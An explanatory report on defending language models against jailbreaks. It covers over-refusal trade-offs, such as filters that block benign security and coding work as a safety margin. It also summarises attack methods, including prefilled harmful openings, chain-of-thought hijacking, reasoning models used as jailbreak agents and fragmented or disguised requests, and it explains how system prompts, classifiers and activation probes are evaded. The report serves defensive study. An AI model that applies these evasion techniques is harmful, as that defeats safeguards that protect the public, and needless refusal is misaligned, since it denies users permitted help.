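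Supplying the first words of a refusal to a pre-trained Llama 2 model with no safety training cut its rate of harmful replies from 69% to as little as 2%. The safety-trained version refused every request when no opening words were supplied, but it gave harmful replies 42% of the time when supplied with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

Chat users normally can't write the start of the model's reply, although some developer APIs have allowed it. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reached a 100% success rate against the Claude models of the time, and such a feature was one of the methods it used. But chat users can ask the model to open its reply in a particular way, as the prompts in *Jailbroken* did. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusals were shallow, which helps explain why such a small request had such a large effect.

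Based on the same finding, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on replies that begin with some harmful text and then turn into a refusal. This lowered the 42% success rate to about 3%. GCG's success rate on the same set of requests fell only from 37% to 18%, so the model still had other weaknesses.

Measurements by Song and colleagues are consistent with this. Just before an open model starts its reply, its internal activations usually distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones quite well, even in models with little safety training. Words of refusal also become more probable after a harmful prompt, but often not probable enough for the model to produce them. In such cases, the model fails to turn the internal signal into a refusal. When a request is in an unfamiliar encoding, refusal may fail earlier because the activations give no clear signal of harm.

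### Whether better reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it answers may recognize a disguised harmful request before it starts its response. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied the computing time o1-preview and o1-mini had for reasoning and attacked them in several ways. In many tests, more reasoning reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, without any training against the attacks. It helped less where the safety rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could find an interpretation that allowed the request.

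Another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, describes a new attack that exploits a model's reasoning. The prompt makes the model work through a long harmless problem before it reaches the harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of HarmBench requests across four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In tests on open models, the internal signal that leads to refusal weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer, which may explain why the attack works. The models are now old, and their developers may have fixed this vulnerability.

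Attackers can use reasoning models too. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver told four reasoning models to persuade nine other models to give harmful help, and left them to plan the conversations alone. Across all the pairings, the attacking models obtained harmful help for 97% of 70 requests, although some targets resisted far better than others.

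It's risky to assume that safety will improve as models get smarter. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, compares models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies acknowledges that GPQA is a crude measure of reasoning. The talk attributes most of the recent progress to targeted investment by companies, both in separate classifiers and in additional training.

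The two OpenAI experiments are consistent with this view. Reasoning improved safety in models trained to apply safety rules as they reasoned. A model without that training might use the same ability to work out a better answer to a harmful question.

### Current models without their filters

Companies also test the model alone to see how much refusal training contributes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits the increase to new training techniques.

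Such comparisons need care. According to the system card, OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts for its fixed test on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the prompts were designed to get past earlier GPT models. This will make the earlier models look worse, so part of Astra's lead may come from the choice of prompts. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that had no part in Astra's training, and refusal rates were high across the tests, so Astra had not simply memorised the training attacks.

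OpenAI also ran attackers that hold a conversation, react to the model's answers and change their approach. For an attack budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. This standard is much harder to meet than an average. A model with an independent 91.5% chance of withstanding each attack would withstand ten in a row only 41% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

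Developers can train a model to refuse more requests from some users than from others. OpenAI trained Astra to decline a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. This lets OpenAI be more careful with a few users without refusing more requests from the rest, provided that it identifies the right accounts.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show the division between model and filters unusually clearly. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable comes with the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access.

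For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for Mythos 5.1, tested without Fable's additional safeguards. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and in longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. It was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had kept a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests while refusing very few harmless requests.

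Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, so its results are a 2026 example of capability and refusal moving in different directions. Most of the tests measured how the model handles harmful requests in general, and they don't give a jailbreak success rate that can be compared with OpenAI's 91.5%. Anthropic also tested the model as it runs on claude.ai, its chat site, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations.

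## System prompts as a defence

A provider can also write safety rules into the system prompt and change them without retraining the model. According to *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle conflicting instructions, system prompts typically set the model's role, task, output format and safety guidelines for the whole conversation. A system prompt helps against a jailbreak only if the model gives it priority over what the user writes.

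### Text with a label

The provider's software marks each part of a conversation with special tokens that show its role, such as system prompt or user message. Users normally can't enter these tokens, but they can write text that imitates a system message. The tokens are part of the model's input, and they affect the reply only in the ways the model learned in training. A model without this training might treat the system prompt as merely the first text in the conversation.

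OpenAI ranks four kinds of message. Its own system messages come first, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and material from tools such as web search. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the rule in symbols. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

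Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system prompt forbids giving drug doses. The model can obey it and still answer in Spanish if the user asks, but no reply can satisfy both the system prompt and a request for a dose, so the system prompt takes precedence. Taken literally, this rule would also discard the request for Spanish if it came in the same message as the request for a dose, so a useful model has to treat the two requests separately.

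### Training the priority

*Instruction-hierarchy training* teaches a model to apply this ranking. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request into parts, such as a poem's topic and its language, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

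Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model against an attacking model. Each exercise has a high-ranked rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. The attacking model writes a message that conflicts with the rule, gets feedback on whether the model in training broke it, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. The model in training then earns a reward for keeping the rule. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks too, because grading them takes another language model, and the model in training could learn to exploit that grader's mistakes.

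They trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and paid 127 people to attack it, with bounties for success. The testers broke the original model's rules in 36.2% of tasks and the retrained model's in 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against the retrained one (52 on average, compared with 33). The tasks involved simple rules rather than dangerous knowledge, but the training also improved safety. With a written safety policy in the system prompt, the retrained model gave unsafe replies in 0.7% of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original, and remained about as helpful.

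To discourage needless refusals, the training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed these examples, the model's score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Its helpfulness in the safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while its safety score rose only from 0.96 to 0.97.

### How reliably models follow it

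Geng, Li and colleagues found in *Control Illusion* (2025) that six leading models did not consistently follow the system prompt over the user's instructions, even when the two conflicted only on formatting.

More recent models do better, but they vary a great deal. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time.

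The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. In a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, models complied with a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Compliance rose to 93.2% when the system prompt added clauses to close loopholes and an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

McCauley and colleagues used fixed, single-turn requests, so their scores probably overstate how well a rule would survive a persistent attacker. On the other hand, models also failed 3.4% of control tests in which the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, so not every failure came from a conflict.

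*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares eight models and finds that when the system prompt and the user conflict, some models tend to follow the system prompt, some tend to follow the user, and some ignore which role an instruction comes from. Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user. Its internal activations indicate which instruction it will follow, and changing them in a suitable direction raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. That experiment covered only four conflicts over format, wording and style, so the results may differ for safety rules.

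### Reminders and optimised prompts

The simplest defensive prompt reminds the model to behave responsibly. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested one reminder before the user's message and another after it, using 58 jailbreaks from a public website combined with 10 harmful requests. With the reminders, the attack success rate fell from 67% to 19% against ChatGPT and from 20% to 5% against GPT-4.

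The starting rate for ChatGPT is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had worked on it more than 20% of the time. The reminder lowered the rate much less for Vicuna, an open model whose makers had not emphasised safety in training, from 87% to 70%. This suggests that a reminder mostly strengthens refusals that a model has already learned. ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it on a standard set of language tasks, but such tasks don't show whether it had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

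Researchers still use a safety reminder in the system prompt as a baseline, for example in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found that such a reminder cut attack success from 50% to 10% on one small open model and from 45% to 5% on another. The test used only 20 attack prompts per model, and its automatic judge misclassified some refusals as successful attacks, so the finding that the reminder helps is more credible than the size of the reduction.

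A program can also search for the defensive text. *Robust Prompt Optimization*, or RPO, looks for a string of tokens to add after the user's message. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, set up the search much like adversarial training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and only the added string s changes:

min_s Σ_x L_safe(T\*(x), s), where T\*(x) = argmin_{T∈A} L_adv(T(x), s).

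Here x is a harmful request and A is a set of known jailbreaks. L_adv is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and L_safe is low when it is likely to refuse. The program finds T\*, the jailbreak that works best against the current string. It then uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token in the string, tests a random sample of them, and keeps the one that makes a refusal most likely. It repeats the replacement step many times, updating T\* at intervals.

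The search requires a model whose gradients the defender can compute, but it produces ordinary text that also works with other models. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, RPO reduced attack success to 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues also argued mathematically that RPO should improve robustness to attacks outside the search. But that improvement could be small, and Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO with adaptive attacks.

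Added instructions may become less useful as models get better at ranking messages. Guo and colleagues tested several additions, such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message. Most made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. With the retrained version, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of capability, and some additions reduced robustness.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

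The study of open models by Bayoumi and colleagues compares prompt-based defences before and after the attacker adapts. One defence adds a reminder after the user's message. Another, *spotlighting*, puts markers around the message and uses the system prompt to tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The layered defence uses both, then has the same model check the reply for harm in a fresh context.

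Bayoumi and colleagues first ran 300 harmful requests from HarmBench once each. Then a small attacking model tried each request up to ten times, revising its prompt after every failure. To measure needless refusals, they also asked 250 questions from the XSTest benchmark that sound harmful but aren't. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and defence | Attack success, fixed prompts | Attack success, ten attempts | Harmless questions refused |
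|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminder | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

The defences still help against ten attempts, but far less than against the fixed prompts. The fixed test also doesn't show the large difference between the reminder and spotlighting on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating text as data more easily than out of a plain safety obligation. Another possible reason is that spotlighting depends on an instruction in the system prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B tends to follow the user instead. The experiment can't separate these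 explanations.

Combining two prompt-based defences added little protection. With fixed prompts on Qwen, spotlighting plus the reminder let through 18.3% of attacks, compared with 20.3% for spotlighting alone. Checking the reply brought the figure down to 9.7%. The two prompt-based defences often failed on the same requests, and the adaptive attacker beat the reminder on 73% of the requests where it beat spotlighting.

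The trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing harmless requests depends heavily on the model. For each one-point rise in harmless refusals, the reminder lowered the adaptive attacker's success by 11.7 points on Qwen but only about 2.1 points on Llama. The added instructions caused most of the layered defence's mistaken refusals, while the check on the reply caused 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. These refusals were measured on XSTest, which contains only questions likely to provoke them, so ordinary users would see fewer.

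Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare harmless users by adding protection only when a classifier flagged the prompt as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final design applies the full protection to every request.

### Whether a system prompt can be a security boundary

Security engineers call something a "boundary" if it stops an attacker no matter what the attacker sends. Wallace and colleagues compare a model without an instruction hierarchy to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solve this problem by giving programs different levels of access, which the processor enforces. If an ordinary program tries to write to protected memory, the processor blocks it, no matter how the programmer wrote the request.

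Hierarchy training teaches a language model which instructions take priority, but nothing outside the model enforces that order. The rule and the attack arrive in the same stream of text, and the attacker is targeting the same model that has to apply the rule. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the retrained GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. A separate check on the reply at least keeps the attacker's original message away from the checker.

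*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) argues that a strong system prompt should pre-empt many attacks if the model follows the instruction hierarchy, but acknowledges that models can give the user's request too much weight. Xu and colleagues list the safety reminder as a defence that needs no training, no second model and only one run of the model per request. A provider can also change a system prompt within minutes of learning about a new jailbreak, long before it could retrain the model. An application developer who rents access to a model may have few other options.

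The test by Xie and colleagues resembles an attack by someone who copies a prompt from a website, and the reminder stopped most attempts in that test. System prompts are a sensible defence against such casual misuse, but the results with ten attempts are a strong reason not to rely on them to protect dangerous information.

### Keeping the prompt secret

Wallace and colleagues note that a system prompt may contain business logic, safety rules or even passwords, and that knowing it can help with other attacks. For example, an attacker who has read a safety reminder can write instructions to cancel it. In the study by Xie and colleagues, some of the jailbreaks that got past the safety reminder contained instructions not to mention responsible behaviour, although their writers couldn't have seen that reminder.

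A system prompt is hard to keep secret because attackers can often get a model to repeat it even when the prompt forbids this. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to refuse such requests but still answer basic questions, such as whether it could browse the web. This improved its defence against extraction by 63%.

Anthropic doesn't try to prevent users from extracting its system prompts. In a 2026 post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it wrote that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt poses no cybersecurity risk, and noted that it publishes the prompts itself. In the same post, Anthropic grades jailbreaks largely by the harmful abilities they unlock, and reading the prompt unlocks none by itself. Publishing the prompts also fits Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

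Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chat apps in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). According to ITPro, the company said this would help developers and the public understand how its models work. The published text isn't always the full prompt. VentureBeat reported that the first release left out the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that runs code in a window beside the chat.

Anthropic's policy of publishing its system prompts doesn't cover other companies' prompts. Dataconomy (2024) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the published prompts don't affect the API, where developers write their own. If a developer's prompt contains a password, extracting the prompt is a serious breach. The safest remedy is to keep the password out of the prompt, because a model may repeat anything in its context.

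## Filters on prompts and replies

A rule in a system prompt fails when an attacker gets the model to stop following it. A filter is a separate classifier, so the attacker has to get past it as well as the model. Most filters give each text a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the provider chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

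### Defences that need only the prompt

DoubtProbe and AlcaTRAz both work only on the text of the prompt. DoubtProbe blocks prompts that look suspicious, while AlcaTRAz rewrites every prompt and blocks none.

DoubtProbe relies on the idea that a disguised request is hard to summarise faithfully. A language model breaks the prompt into a structured list of its parts, then rebuilds the prompt from that list without seeing the original. If the attacker has scattered or encoded the harmful request, the list will often miss some of it, and the rebuilt prompt is weaker or vaguer. The system then compares the two versions and flags the prompt if something important is missing. A separate check examines the original prompt for harmful intent. The system blocks the prompt if either check flags it.

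Yin and colleagues tested each check alone and then both together, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Success of role-play prompts | Success of code-like prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Comparison only | 42.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Direct reading only | 32.6 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Both | 24.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The comparison is very good at catching requests hidden in code-like structures but almost useless against role play, which can be written in fluent prose that a summary preserves. Averaged over nine sets of attack prompts, the full system cut the attack success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%. Three programs that revised their prompts against the defence succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fluent attacks remain difficult to stop, and that they tested neither images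 nor models that use tools.

Some rival defences let fewer attacks through than DoubtProbe but refused far more harmless prompts. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, let through only 0.4% of attacks in the same tests but refused 96% of harmless prompts. DoubtProbe could still refuse too often for a popular chatbot. It refused 2.2% of the ordinary instructions in one test set, which would be 22,000 refusals per million requests.

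AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation at certain positions in the prompt. Its designers assumed that many jailbreaks depend on precise wording, while ordinary questions keep their meaning with a few stray marks added. To find a good insertion rule, a program started with 50 random ones, tried each on 230 training prompts, and recombined the most successful over 105 generations.

Reš and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 10 for how fully they answered the request. Across 33 models, the average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48 on harmful requests, but only from 8.62 to 8.35 on harmless questions. However, 26.9% of the attacks still got replies scoring 8 or more, down from 49.8%.

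Reš and colleagues list several other limits. The same judging model guided the search and scored the final results, so the rule may be fitted to that judge's quirks. The harmless questions were all short and factual, and might not reveal damage to a long piece of code. They also didn't compare the learned rule with random punctuation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the learning was necessary. Occasionally a model answered a rewritten prompt after refusing the original.

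Neither defence checks the model's reply. DoubtProbe predicts from the prompt alone what the model might write. AlcaTRAz does not classify prompts as harmful or harmless, so it produces no alerts for the provider to investigate.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's filters can read both sides of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which is named after its "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, restrict help with purifying controlled chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted content, the filter learns to block too much.

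A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, together with harmful and harmless replies. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text and trains smaller language models to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

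The first version had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply. After each token of the reply, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the reply stopped if the estimate crossed the threshold. Users could therefore see the text as the model generated it, without waiting for a check on the finished reply.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points in refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

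In automated tests on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic had tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44% of traffic. The false alarm rate also depends on how much the rules cover. It was about 1.74% when Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones.

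A good classifier also needs software that acts on its decision. During red teaming of the prototype, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for a short paragraph, after the filter had flagged a reply.

### Why the filter needs both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two gaps left by checking prompts and replies separately. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble them, so the prompt classifier received only the fragments. An attacker could also tell the model to disguise its reply, for example by using harmless names for dangerous substances. The reply classifier then missed the harmful content because the disguise was explained only in the prompt.

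These attacks made the model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Anthropic because it suggests that someone could find a version that barely reduces the model's capability.

The exchange classifier reads the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens alongside the prompt. It can therefore see how the prompt told the model to disguise its reply, and it can more easily spot a request split into pieces once the model starts combining them. Anthropic didn't need a new training method, because its existing prompt classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

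With the exchange classifier, red teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with the separate classifiers. The exchange classifier can still miss disguised content that it fails to decode, and it can't connect a harmless-looking exchange with related ones in other conversations. It also cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to read every reply.

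### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Anthropic's next system was a cascade in which a small classifier screened everything and a larger one screened only what the small one flagged. The small classifier could raise many false alarms because a flag triggered a check by the larger classifier instead of a refusal.

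The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Checking 100 exchanges therefore took as much compute as about 43 runs of the large classifier instead of 100, with the small classifier accounting for 33 and the large one for 10. Together with newer classifier models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The small classifier now accounted for about 77% of the compute, so the best way to save more was to replace it with something that used less.

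### Reading the model's own activations

The January 2026 system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the protected model processes each token, it computes thousands of activations that the provider would otherwise discard. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = v · a_t + b.

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model. The list of weights is v, and b is a constant. A high z_t means the exchange looks harmful at that point, and 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t)) converts z_t into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a Google model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion per token.

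A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training Anthropic averages the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

A brief spike in the scores then has little effect, while a harmful passage keeps the average high. Shorter and much longer windows both worked less well. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives older scores less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

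A harder problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same ordinary chemistry question, and only one later turns harmful. A standard loss treats the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards assigning a 50% probability of harm to an innocent question.

Anthropic's *softmax-weighted loss* avoids this by giving each token a different weight:

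L = Σ_t ω_t · BCE(y, z̄_t), where ω_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ).

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of error that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

If the opening question scores −4 and the later harmful passage scores 3, each token in the harmful passage counts about 1,100 times as much as a token in the opening, so training barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any sudden high score, so training heavily penalises the mistake that would cut off a real user's answer.

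On a fixed set of jailbreaks from human red teamers, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone. When its score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores:

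z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

In an invented example, a probe score of 2 on its own would mean an 88% probability of harm. If the classifier scores the text at −4, the combined score is −0.7, or a 33% probability. The exact weights don't matter much, since equal weights worked nearly as well in testing. The combination helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

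Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a closer look. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or 500 in a million, which it would have blocked in actual use.

### Cost and refusals

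*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four systems. The cost column covers only the filters and sets the cost of the separate classifiers at 100%.

| System | Relative computing cost (%) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050 |

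The last system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade, but it refused about 140 more exchanges per million. The refusal comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the systems at different times, and traffic changes.

The 0.38% from 2025 doesn't belong in this table because it was an increase in refusals on a small sample, with older classifiers, different thresholds and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic still compares it with the new 0.05% and reports an 87% drop. The drop is about 32% from the table's 0.073%, which is a closer comparison. The reduction in compute is much more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

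### Why most flags are false alarms

A flag rate of 0.05% sounds tiny, but truly harmful requests may be rarer still. Suppose that ten exchanges in a million are harmful. The filter flags 500. Even if it catches all ten, the other 490 flags are false alarms. In symbols,

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) · P(harmful) / P(flagged) ≤ 1 × 0.00001 / 0.0005 = 2%.

The figure of ten harmful exchanges is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real number, but the conclusion holds for any rare harm. For half of its flags to be right in this example, a filter that caught all ten could flag only 20 exchanges in total, a flag rate of 0.002%.

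A provider therefore can't conclude from one flag that a user is dangerous. If each flag came from a different person, banning all 500 users would punish at least 490 innocent people. Withholding one answer does less harm, so a filter can do it on evidence too weak to justify a ban.

The calculation also shows why a provider can't judge a filter by its flag rate alone. A filter that flags 500 exchanges at random has the same flag rate as a good one and would probably catch none of the ten. The provider also needs to know what share of harmful exchanges the filter catches, and it has to estimate that from testers' attacks.

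### Probes at other companies

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over an entire prompt can miss one harmful paragraph among thousands of harmless tokens. They got better results by using the highest score anywhere in the prompt, or the highest average over a window of ten tokens. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

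Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe allows prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and a language model decides only the cases in between. The cascade made fewer errors than either part alone when the language model read about 8% of prompts, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts, and they say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

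Cyber misuse often takes place in long sessions where the model runs commands and edits files. A single label for such a session doesn't show which part was harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes a probe trained on about a million chunks of sessions. Each chunk contains one request, action or explanation, and a language model labeled each one. Unlike Anthropic's linear probe, this probe has a small memory that it updates at every token, so a score can depend on what happened much earlier in the session.

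With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the difficult harmless sessions used for calibration, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained specifically on cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that had one attempt at each chunk. The test also left out chunks that the labelling model couldn't classify confidently, which are probably the hardest.

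On single harmful requests, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. They also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions. Of 3,217 harmless ones, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole and the probe scored every token. The same probe with the same thresholds flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, which were much closer to hacking. A filter's flag rate also depends on its traffic, so a security company would see many more interruptions than a web designer.

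Even a small probe adds some delay. Alfano and colleagues measured it with 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

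### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with filters that blocked a much larger safety margin of probably harmless requests than those of any earlier model.

Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.9, and rewording it lowers the score to 0.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the reworded request through, while one with a threshold of 0.2 still blocks it. But the lower threshold's extra margin also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so they unlock requests inside the margin and not the dangerous ones beyond it.

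For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
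| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

The high-risk row includes much of the daily work of security professionals. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and the only difference is whether the system's owner has given permission. A filter can't check that from the text, so better training alone won't enable it to tell them apart.

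Anthropic knowingly accepts false alarms in the low-risk row. It also expects some in the benign row, although it doesn't intend to block anything there. Shortly after launch, Amazon researchers found a way around the cyber filter, and Anthropic retrained the filter to block that technique in more than 99% of cases. The retrained filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

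A large margin is easier to accept if a blocked user still gets an answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), at launch Fable 5 passed risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't complete the most dangerous ones. Users with ordinary questions might hardly notice the switch, but it does little for those who chose Fable 5 because Opus couldn't solve their problem. The arrangement is also safe only as long as the older model is too weak to help an attacker.

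### The biology block

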